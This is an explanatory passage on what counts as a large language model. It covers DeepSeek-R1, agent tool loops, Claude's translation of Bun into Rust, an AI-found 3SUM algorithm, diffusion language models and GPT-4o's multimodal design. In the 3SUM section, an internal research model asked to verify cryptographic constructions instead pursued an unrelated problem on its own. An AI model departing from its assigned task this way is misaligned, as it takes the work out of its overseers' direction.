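During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If textbook solutions rarely stop and start over, pretraining teaches a model that starting over is unlikely. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely when it tends to lead to correct answers.

Like GPT-3, R1 writes by assigning probabilities to the next token, so it is a language model by the textbook definition. However, those probabilities no longer estimate how a text from the corpus would continue. InstructGPT had already moved in this direction, but its training penalized departures from one fixed starting point and included some ordinary pretraining.

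R1 meets all four criteria for an LLM. It generates text, its pretraining text is 14,800 times Rogers and Luccioni's minimum, and one set of parameters does mathematics, programming and conversation at a user's request. Unlike GPT-3, it consistently scores lower when the prompt includes worked examples, so its developers advise users simply to describe the problem. Some definitions of an LLM require few-shot learning, and these fit R1 badly.

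### Tool calls and loops

R1 could not use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Its developers expected to fix this in the next version, since building a training environment for tool use is not hard.

The network needs no new parts to use tools. The prompt lists the available tools and the format for requesting one. When the model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, as when a chatbot searches the web. An agent is a model that works towards a goal in such a loop until it writes a final reply instead of another request.

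As an invented example, suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a test of some calendar software fails:

| Step | The model writes | The program appends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a request to run the tests | `days_in_february(2000): expected 29, got 28` |
| 2 | a request to open the file with that function | the file, with the leap-year rule `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` |
| 3 | a request to add `or year % 400 == 0` to the rule | a message that the file has changed |
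| 4 | a request to run the tests again | `12 passed` |
| 5 | a reply that explains the error and the fix | nothing, and the loop ends |

The model had no information about the file at step 1, and it needed the rule from step 2 to choose the change in step 3. All the information it gathers about the problem is in the growing text, which it has to process again at every step, although software can store and reuse much of that work.

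### Translating Bun into Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, where programmers mostly have to release memory explicitly, and many of its crashes came from errors in doing so. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors. In May 2026 Bun's creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this took 11 days.

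Sumner spent three hours planning with Claude, producing a guide to matching Zig patterns with Rust ones, and then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. About 50 loops then did the work, each with its own job, such as translating files, fixing compiler errors or getting tests to pass. In the translation loop, one copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the first copy's reasoning, because Sumner expected a copy to be too lenient with its own work. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once.

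The first full attempt went wrong within two minutes, when copies sharing one folder ran version-control commands that undid each other's changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the loop's instructions to forbid those commands.

Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on the Zig and Rust versions. The tests gave the agents feedback, much as the answer checker did for R1-Zero. The suite made nearly 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

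The models read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, or one for every 113 they read. The finished change added about a million lines, which works out to nearly 700 written tokens per line. Most of those tokens were presumably reasoning, reviews and discarded drafts. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

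Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, but Rust's release builds leave out `debug_assert!` along with its expression, and in one place the program needed that expression to run.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so the account is not neutral. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has run on the Rust version since June. The programmer Simon Willison checked an installed copy and found a Bun version number that had not yet been publicly released, which he considered convincing evidence (Willison, 2026).

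### Refuting the 3SUM hypothesis

Translating Bun meant reproducing behaviour that already existed. Research in mathematics has no finished version to copy.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −5, 1, 4, 9 the answer is yes, because −5 + 1 + 4 = 0. The standard method takes on the order of *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and decades of work had sped it up only by factors that grow very slowly. Many computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent, and used this "3SUM hypothesis" as evidence that many other problems are hard.

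*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes it with a method that takes on the order of *n*<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and the model instead produced the algorithm in one session of 16 million output tokens, without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, and derived further results.

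The algorithm uses known reductions to turn 3SUM into the task of computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. It starts from a method for multiplying such matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and omits the operations needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other known identities, without success.

Ignoring constant factors, the new method is faster by a factor of *n*<sup>0.0008</sup>, which is about 1% for a million numbers and reaches a factor of 2 only when *n* is 2<sup>1250</sup>. The saving is too small to matter in practice, but it disproves the hypothesis that no such saving was possible.

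Anthropic also used a model to write the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because a program could not easily check them, but a program can check any proof that a person or model has formalised in Lean.

### Errors on easy questions

Models that can do this still fail at tasks that most people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such prompts. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

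The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly to separate what a model can do from what it does reliably. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to answer every variant correctly on every try. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between the share of families it solved at least sometimes and the share it solved every time.

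These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test can still show which kinds of task models get wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks. Longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Another benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), tests only visual perception, and no model got more than 27.5% of its counting questions right.

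Small error rates matter more for agents than for single answers. If a task takes 20 steps and each has an independent 97% chance of succeeding, all 20 succeed only 54% of the time. The Bun project used tests, compilers and reviewers to catch errors before they accumulated. Without such checks, the reliability of each step limits how long an agent can safely run.

### The "stochastic parrot" objection

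Some critics hold that such models only recombine text and understand none of it. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a careful version of this argument in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argue that a system that learns only from form, such as strings of text, cannot learn meaning because it never encounters what speakers intend.

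Their thought experiment has two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and starts answering in place of one person. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, and its replies are useless. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the idea its popular name, calling LLMs "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability "without any reference to meaning".

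At least one prediction that Bender and Koller drew from the argument has failed. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got poor answers, and argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3, trained only to predict the next token, solved every two-digit addition in its developers' tests. A defender can reply that doing sums correctly is not the same as knowing what numbers are, but then correct answers no longer count as evidence either way.

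Training has also changed since 2020. Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems that learn from text alone, and they accepted that other kinds of data might teach a system some meaning. R1's rewards depend on whether code runs and whether a result is correct, and an agent's input includes the results of its actions. This weakens their argument as it applies to code and mathematics, but much less as it applies to words like "bear", because checking equations doesn't connect a system to actual bears.

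Interpretability research, which examines the inside of networks, tests a different part of the claim, that models track something beyond patterns of words. In a study first published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model had evidently learned something about the game that produced the lists. But Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, so the result is only suggestive about models of ordinary language.

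The 3SUM algorithm refutes a cruder version of the objection, that these models can only repeat or reshuffle what people have already written. Nobody had written this algorithm down, and the Lean proof rules out the possibility that it only looks correct. Months earlier, in March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a different open problem that he had been working on for several weeks. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Knuth writes of having to revise his opinions about generative AI.

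Sceptics can still question how the models reach their results. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, an article in Gary Marcus's newsletter, attributes recent AI results in mathematics to patient, systematic searching in places that most mathematicians would find too exhausting. The 3SUM algorithm partly fits that description, since it adapts a method from 1982 and relies on known reductions. But mathematicians also build most new results from old ones, so recombining known ideas is not evidence that the models lack understanding.

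The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are weaker evidence for the parrot view than they seem, because most concern what is in a picture and the best models got nearly all the prompts right on most tries. But they show that a model's success at a hard task does not guarantee success at an easy one, as it usually would for a person. A model's success with a proof is therefore little indication of how far to trust it with a photograph.

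The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "understanding". If understanding requires an intention to communicate, as Bender and Koller's definition of meaning suggests, no test score can establish it. If it means the ability to use information correctly in new situations, current models have a good deal of it in mathematics and programming and less in vision. The second definition is more useful for deciding which tasks to rely on a model for. Neither definition affects whether R1 is an LLM, because understanding is not one of the four criteria.

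## Stable Diffusion and LLaDA: images and text made by repeated refinement

Stable Diffusion, a 2022 generative AI model that isn't a language model, turns a written description into a picture. LLaDA, a 2025 language model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions and writes code. Both use diffusion, which means they start from noise and refine the whole output over several rounds. LLaDA doesn't write from left to right as GPT-3 and R1 do, so it can help settle whether an LLM has to.

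### Earlier image generators

Before diffusion, two common designs for image generation were the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the variational autoencoder (VAE). A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator that turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generator makes each image in a single pass, but training is unstable and often captures only part of the variety in the training images. A VAE has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list. Training keeps the lists close to a standard normal distribution, so decoding a list drawn at random from that distribution gives a new image. VAEs are easier to train, but Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) rate VAE images below GAN images in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with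 Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper that introduced the design Stable Diffusion uses.

### Learning to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise into a training image, and a network learns to predict the noise. If *x*<sub>0</sub> is the image and *ε* the noise, the mixture at noise level *t* is:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

At low noise levels *a<sub>t</sub>* is close to 1, and at the highest it is close to 0. The loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the network's prediction, averaged over images, noise and noise levels:

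$$L = E\left[ \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2 \right]$$

Suppose an image has three pixels with the values (0.8, −0.4, 0.2), and the noise is (−0.5, 1.0, 0.3). With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, the mixture is (0.34, 0.28, 0.34), so three different pixels now look almost the same. If the network predicts noise of (−0.4, 0.8, 0.3), the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.05. Removing the predicted noise from the mixture gives (0.725, −0.25, 0.2), which is close to the original image. The network can make good predictions only if it has learned which patterns are likely in real images.

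To make a picture, a program starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps. A single step works badly because almost pure noise could have come from a huge number of images, and the network's estimate is a blur of them. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the program uses that prediction to estimate the finished image, then mixes the estimate with a smaller amount of the same noise. The table shows this process for one pixel, with invented predictions.

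| Step | Image weight *a* | Noise weight *b* | Current value | Predicted noise | Estimate of the finished pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

In step 1 the estimate is (1.20 − 0.96 × 1.10) / 0.28, or 0.51. The value for step 2 is then 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.80 × 1.10, or 1.19. Real systems take more steps. Rombach and colleagues used 250 in their main text-to-image test and acknowledge that this makes diffusion slower than a GAN.

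Doing all this on pixels takes a lot of computing. The strongest earlier diffusion models took 150 to 1,000 days to train on one graphics processor, and making 50,000 images took about five days, or nearly nine seconds per image. Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, which resembles a VAE with a GAN's discriminator added to keep details sharp. It shrinks a 256 × 256-pixel image, which has 196,608 colour values, to a grid of 32 × 32 points with four numbers each, or 4,096 in total. The diffusion model works only on this grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid into a picture.

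Shrinking each side of the image by a factor of 4 to 16 worked best. On a fixed computing budget, models that used pixels or lightly compressed images learned slowly, while shrinking each side by a factor of 32 lost too much detail.

### How a prompt steers the picture

A transformer text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. The noise-predicting network uses the same kind of attention as the decoder of the 2017 transformer, with queries from the image grid and keys and values from the prompt vectors. If the prompt is "a red cube beside a blue ball", the points where the ball is forming can take in information from "blue" and "ball". The loss stays the same, except that the noise prediction also depends on the prompt.

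The paper's text-to-image model had 1.45 billion parameters and was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with captions. Its text encoder was trained along with the rest of the model, whereas the first public version of Stable Diffusion used the ready-made text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions.

A technique called guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The network predicts the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor *s*:

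$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + s \, (\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

If the predictions for a pixel are 0.94 without the prompt and 0.90 with it, and *s* is 1.5, the program uses 0.88. Rombach and colleagues tested the effect with FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Guidance reduced FID from 23.3 to 12.6, close to the scores of GLIDE, a diffusion model with 6 billion parameters (12.2), and Make-A-Scene, an autoregressive image generator with 4 billion (11.8).

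### Why Stable Diffusion is not an LLM

Stable Diffusion passes the prompt test about as well as GPT-3 does, since a user only has to describe a picture in ordinary words. But it fails the first test, because it generates no text and never assigns a probability to a token. If asked for the capital of France, it would produce a picture, which might contain the letters "Paris" but only as coloured pixels.

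Stable Diffusion also fails the second test. Its training text consists of image captions, which serve only as input, and its loss does not reward predicting words. People use one Stable Diffusion model for many kinds of picture, so it is reasonable to call it a foundation model. A model can evidently follow a written description without being a language model in the textbook sense.

### Masks instead of noise

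Text needs a different kind of noise, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot make the word "dog" slightly different. LLaDA's developers replaced tokens with a mask token, as BERT's had done. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the main difference. BERT's training hides a fixed 15% of the tokens, while LLaDA's draws a new share *t* between 0 and 1 for every text. LLaDA therefore learns to fill a single gap in a nearly complete text and also to begin a text when everything is hidden. Its loss is:

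$$L = -E\left[ \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{masked}} \log P(x_i \mid x_t) \right]$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the partly masked text. Suppose *t* is 0.5 and the program masks two tokens of a four-token text. If the network gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their losses add up to 0.69 + 1.39, or 2.08. Dividing by 0.5 gives 4.16, an estimate of the total loss for all four tokens.

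The change in masking turns a gap-filler into a proper language model, whose probabilities for all possible texts add up to 1. In the language whose only texts are "red red" and "blue blue", BERT's scores add up to 2. LLaDA starts with both words hidden, gives the first word it reveals a probability of 1/2, and gives the second, with the first in view, a probability of 1. Each text therefore has a probability of 1/2, and the total is 1. For real texts, LLaDA's loss is an upper bound on the negative log probability that the model gives to a text, and it equals the average loss of a model that reveals the tokens one at a time in a random order.

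LLaDA is a transformer in which each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its developers trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third as much as GPT-3. They then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million prompts with answers, hiding only tokens in the answers.

### One sentence in four rounds

Suppose the prompt is "Where do penguins live?" and the program is set to fill in an eight-token answer over four rounds. The answer starts as eight masks. In each round, LLaDA predicts every masked token at once, and the program keeps the two most probable predictions and masks the rest again. The predictions in this example are invented.

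| Round | Complete draft | Newly kept tokens | Text after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penguins penguins live in the the . . | "penguins" (0.72), final "." (0.90) | _ penguins _ _ _ _ _ . |
| 2 | Most penguins live in the the hemisphere . | "live" (0.93), "in" (0.88) | _ penguins live in _ _ _ . |
| 3 | Most penguins live in the southern hemisphere . | "the" (0.95), "hemisphere" (0.90) | _ penguins live in the _ hemisphere . |
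| 4 | Most penguins live in the southern hemisphere . | "Most" (0.84), "southern" (0.97) | Most penguins live in the southern hemisphere . |

The first draft is nonsense because the network predicts the token at each position independently of its predictions for the others. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, a survey (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of "she sell", which mixes "she sells" with "they sell". Later drafts improve because the network can use the kept tokens on both sides of a gap. In round 4, the network predicts "southern" with the help of "hemisphere", which a left-to-right model would not have written yet.

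In this procedure, the program never changes a token it has kept, so an early mistake stays in the text. Other versions mask some kept tokens again so that the model can replace them. Kuleshov and colleagues report that plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text. A version that masks tokens again scored 0.40 with 1,024 rounds and 0.66 with 4,096, while a left-to-right model scored 0.76.

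Answer length is another difficulty, because the program has to choose the number of masks in advance. LLaDA's developers padded short training answers with end markers so that the model could learn to leave space unused. Because of this padding, the fine-tuned model produced far too many end markers when it kept its most confident tokens first, and it solved only 12.9% of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The developers fixed this by having the model write the answer from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens, finishing each block before starting the next, which raised the score to 73.8%.

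### Tests against left-to-right models of equal size

For their one fully matched comparison, Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same architecture. Across six tests, the two kinds of model improved at a similar rate as training computation grew. At the larger size they had the resources to train only the diffusion model, so they compared LLaDA with their own 7-billion-parameter autoregressive model and with Llama 3 8B. Llama has almost the same number of parameters as LLaDA but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than six times as many. The table compares the base versions of LLaDA and Llama.

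| Test | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| HellaSwag, plausible endings | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| PIQA, everyday physical knowledge | 74.4 | 80.6 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 70.7 | 53.1 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 33.5 | 34.2 |
| CMMLU, exam questions in Chinese | 69.9 | 50.7 |

LLaDA won 8 of 15 such tests. Its large leads in mathematics and Chinese probably come from its training text, as the developers suspect, so these scores are weak evidence about diffusion. The results do show that a diffusion model can learn from examples in a prompt, since several of the tests include them. The developers also generated new mathematics problems that could not have been in anyone's training data. LLaDA solved 64% of the four-step problems and Llama 38%. However, each level of difficulty had only 100 problems, and LLaDA's lead shrank to 6 points on the five-step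 problems.

Llama's chat version was better at programming, scoring 59.8 on HumanEval to LLaDA's 47.6, but it had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Stronger models of similar size, such as Qwen2.5 7B, beat LLaDA on almost everything. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports this gap and presents iLLaDA, a new 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch that does better than earlier diffusion models of its type.

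### Completing poems in reverse

Autoregressive models often learn a fact in only one direction. A model that has read "A is B" many times may fail to name A when asked about B. This weakness is known as the reversal curse. Nie and colleagues tested it with 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems, giving the model one line and asking for the next or the previous one.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
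|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA does almost as well backwards as forwards, as one would expect from training that hides tokens in every possible pattern. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, says that LLaDA thereby breaks the reversal curse. That fairly describes the balance between the two directions, but LLaDA did far worse than the other models in the forward direction, and it beat Qwen in reverse by about 22 of the 496 pairs. The test is better evidence that left-to-right training causes the imbalance than that LLaDA has a practical advantage.

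### Faster text in 2026

LLaDA was not built for speed, and in its developers' tests on generated answers it generally took one round per token, which removes the main benefit of predicting tokens together. Companies have since concentrated on reducing the number of rounds. Mercury, from the company Inception, was the first commercial diffusion LLM and writes more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user.

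Google released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026, and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) advertised it as up to four times faster. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the developers started from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25 billion parameters of which 3.8 billion are active at a time, rather than pretraining a model from scratch. They trained it to refine blocks of 256 tokens, using random tokens from the vocabulary as noise instead of masks. Any token can therefore change until its block is finished, after which the block is fixed and the next one begins.

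A block takes about 12 rounds, and the model produces an average of 20 tokens per pass through the network. Each pass takes only about three times as long as a pass that produces one token, because a chip serving a single user spends most of its time moving parameters out of memory, and handling 256 tokens instead of one adds relatively little time. The model is therefore about seven times as fast as Gemma 4 producing one token per pass.

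Google DeepMind compared several models on AIME mathematics problems, GPQA's graduate-level science questions and LiveCodeBench's programming problems. Gemma 4's speed in this comparison includes the effect of a standard technique in which a small helper model drafts tokens and the main model checks them.

| System | AIME 2026 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
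| DiffusionGemma, used left to right | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| DiffusionGemma, used for diffusion | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| Mercury 2 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash, 100 billion parameters | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |

The speeds are only roughly comparable, because Google DeepMind measured Mercury 2 through its public interface and ran LLaDA 2.1 on eight processors newer than the single one it used for its own models. DiffusionGemma is still clearly the fastest, finishing an average AIME problem in 4.7 seconds, but it gives up quality for that speed, most of all on AIME. Mercury 2 scored higher on all three tests at about 40% of the speed.

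DiffusionGemma's lower scores come partly from the way it writes, because the same parameters do better on all three tests when they generate text from left to right. Another likely cause is that training it for speed also shortened its reasoning. It wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem, while Gemma 4 wrote about 7,200. It also occasionally gets stuck repeating a word such as "the". Its speed advantage is largest for a single user, and with about 32 or more simultaneous users, Gemma 4 produces more tokens in total on the same chip.

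Refining a whole block can help when an answer comes before its justification. Google DeepMind asked both models to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, reached −25 and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also had −1 in its first draft, but changed it to −15 in the next, and by the fifth round the answer was −25, matching the reasoning. An autoregressive model with its reasoning mode on would normally avoid this problem by working through the steps first.

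A hybrid design may remove the need to choose between diffusion and left-to-right generation. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) presents Uno, an autoregressive model that uses a small set of extra parameters to draft several tokens at once by diffusion. Uno generates text up to three times faster than ordinary left-to-right generation, with the same output probabilities. A version with 8 billion parameters beat DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every test of tool use, programming and long documents that its developers ran.

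### The price of learning every order

Diffusion models are cheap to run for one user but expensive to train. An earlier study had found that they need about 16 times the computation of an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this figure. They found that part of the gap came from the scoring, which averaged over random orders that nobody uses to generate text. When they scored the same models in the order that a program would actually use, the gap fell from 17.8 times to 12.8. It shrank further for models that write in blocks:

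| What the model refines together | Training computation for equal prediction |
|---|---|
| the whole text | 12.8 times |
| blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| blocks of 16 | 6.3 times |
| blocks of 8 | 4.6 times |
| blocks of 4 | 3.0 times |
| one token at a time (autoregressive) | 1 |

Some of the improvement in the block models comes from a more efficient network, without which the figure for blocks of 32 would be 9.6. But training still clearly takes less computation as a model gets closer to writing from left to right, probably because the model has fewer situations to learn. In a sentence of eight tokens, a left-to-right model continues from one of 8 beginnings, while a model that can fill the gaps in any order may face any of 255 combinations of visible and hidden tokens.

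It is less clear how much this matters for useful abilities. By the newer study's fitted curves, a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP gives an autoregressive model a perplexity of about 11 and a whole-text diffusion model about 16, a substantial difference. Yet Nie and colleagues, who developed LLaDA, found similar scores on practical tests at equal computation, using budgets of up to 10²³ FLOP. The two results are hard to reconcile, because better prediction did go with better test scores in the newer study. However, the comparison at LLaDA's larger budgets was not fully matched. Diffusion may also have an advantage where text is scarce. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* cites studies in which diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones when both trained repeatedly on the same limited data.

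### Does an LLM have to write from left to right?

LLaDA meets all four criteria. It generates text, its 2.3 trillion training tokens are 2,300 times the minimum that Rogers and Luccioni propose, and it uses the same parameters for mathematics, translation and conversation, depending on the prompt. It also fits the textbook definition of a language model because it can give the probability of the next word. A program puts a mask after the text and reads the model's prediction for it. LLaDA answered the multiple-choice questions in MMLU this way.

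Writing from left to right is therefore common among LLMs but does not define them. It reduces the computation needed for training and handles texts of any length, and even most fast diffusion models generate blocks of text in that order. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes most modern language models as autoregressive but points out other ways to generate a sequence step by step. One of these, which adds noise to word vectors instead of replacing tokens, is attracting interest again after several years of little attention.

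Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet trained a diffusion language model with as much data and computation as the strongest LLMs. They expect diffusion to become more common because reasoning and reinforcement learning both require generating huge numbers of tokens, which makes faster generation more valuable. It is not yet known whether diffusion can match the best autoregressive models in quality, but the answer would not change which models count as LLMs.

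DiffusionGemma is the clearest argument against limiting the term "LLM" to models that generate text left to right. Its parameters can generate one token at a time or refine 256 tokens at once, depending on the program that runs them. Under the stricter definition, the same parameters would be an LLM in one program but not in another.

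## GPT-4o: language models that also handle images and sound

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is a language model that also accepts pictures, speech and video and can produce pictures and speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes it as an "autoregressive omni model" in which one neural network processes every input and output. OpenAI has published little else about the design, but several open models appear to work on the same principles.

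Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation through a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The transcript also lost the speaker's tone and any background noise. GPT-4o responds to speech in 0.32 seconds on average. OpenAI at first released GPT-4o with only text and image input and text output, and added image output in March 2025.

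### How a picture enters a transformer

A transformer works on vectors, so a picture has to become a sequence of vectors before the model can process it with text. A vision encoder, usually a transformer itself, divides the picture into square patches and computes a vector from the colour values in each patch (3,072 values for a patch of 32 × 32 pixels). A small network called a projector then converts each patch vector to the length that the language model uses for its token vectors. After that, self-attention works as it does for text. If the prompt asks what colour the mug is, the query for "mug" can match the keys of the patches that show the mug.

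OpenAI charges for pictures in tokens, and OpenAI's *Images and vision*, a guide for developers, explains the count. Suppose a user sends GPT-4o a photo of 1024 × 1024 pixels at the "high" detail setting. A program shrinks it to 768 × 768 and covers it with squares of 512 pixels, two across and two down. Each square costs 170 tokens, and every picture costs another 85:

$$4 \times 170 + 85 = 765$$

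A scanned page of 1800 × 2400 pixels also counts as 765 tokens, because the program first shrinks it to 768 × 1024. This reduces a letter 20 pixels tall to less than 9 pixels, so small print may become unreadable. Newer models count patches of 32 × 32 pixels instead. GPT-5.5 can take the same page at full size, as 57 × 75 = 4,275 patches. These counts are for billing, and the network may receive a different number of vectors.

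Sound works in a similar way. If a recording has 16,000 measurements per second and an encoder computes one vector for every 320 of them, a ten-second question becomes 500 vectors. *Mini-Omni2* (2024) describes a small open imitation of GPT-4o that uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, as its audio encoder.

### How a model produces pictures and speech

A language model can take in a picture as patch vectors, but to produce one token by token it needs a fixed list of image tokens to choose from. Some models therefore use a codebook, a numbered list of vectors learned in training, and replace each patch vector with the number of the nearest entry. Suppose the codebook has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and a patch has the vector (0.8, 0.5). The squared distances are 0.29, 0.89 and 0.05, so the third entry is nearest and the patch becomes image token 3.

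Developers can add such tokens to the vocabulary of a language model. *MoETok* (2026) describes doing this with Qwen3.5-4B and training it on text and images with the ordinary next-token loss. For a prompt with text tokens *w* followed by a picture with image tokens *v*, the chain rule gives:

$$P(w, v) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(v_j \mid w_1, \dots, w_m, v_1, \dots, v_{j-1})$$

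The model generates the picture's tokens one after another, and a decoder turns them into pixels. This method loses detail, because one choice from a codebook of 8,192 entries carries 13 bits of information, while a patch of 16 × 16 pixels holds 6,144 bits. The survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) gives this loss as the reason most leading models that read pictures but don't generate them use continuous vectors.

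GPT-4o also generates images autoregressively, according to OpenAI (2025), unlike the company's earlier image generator, DALL·E, which used diffusion. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says the company trained on the joint distribution of online images and text. OpenAI also says GPT-4o can place 10 to 20 different objects correctly in one picture, while other systems struggle with five to eight. The company has not published how GPT-4o turns its predictions into pixels.

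Speech output can work the same way, with audio tokens. The system card reports that during testing, GPT-4o occasionally and mistakenly answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This was probably because the most likely continuation of a recording is more of the same voice, much as GPT-3 continued a writing assignment with more assignments. OpenAI added a classifier that stops the output when the voice differs from the approved one.

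### Three designs

| Design | What passes between the parts | What the language model itself produces | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model with an image reader attached | vectors | text | Kimi K2.5, GLM-5V-Turbo |
| A language model that calls an image generator | a written request, then a finished picture | text | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| One model trained on all media together | nothing, because one network does everything | text, pictures and sometimes sound | LongCat-Next, LLaDA2.0-Uni |

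The first design takes the least computing to build if developers freeze a finished language model and train only a projector, as they did for MiniGPT-4, an early open model. The language model then learns nothing new from pictures. For Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5V-Turbo, developers also trained the language model on the encoder's output, which An and colleagues count as "native" multimodal modelling. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 trained on images from the start of pretraining. Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, describe a Google model that has no separate encoder.

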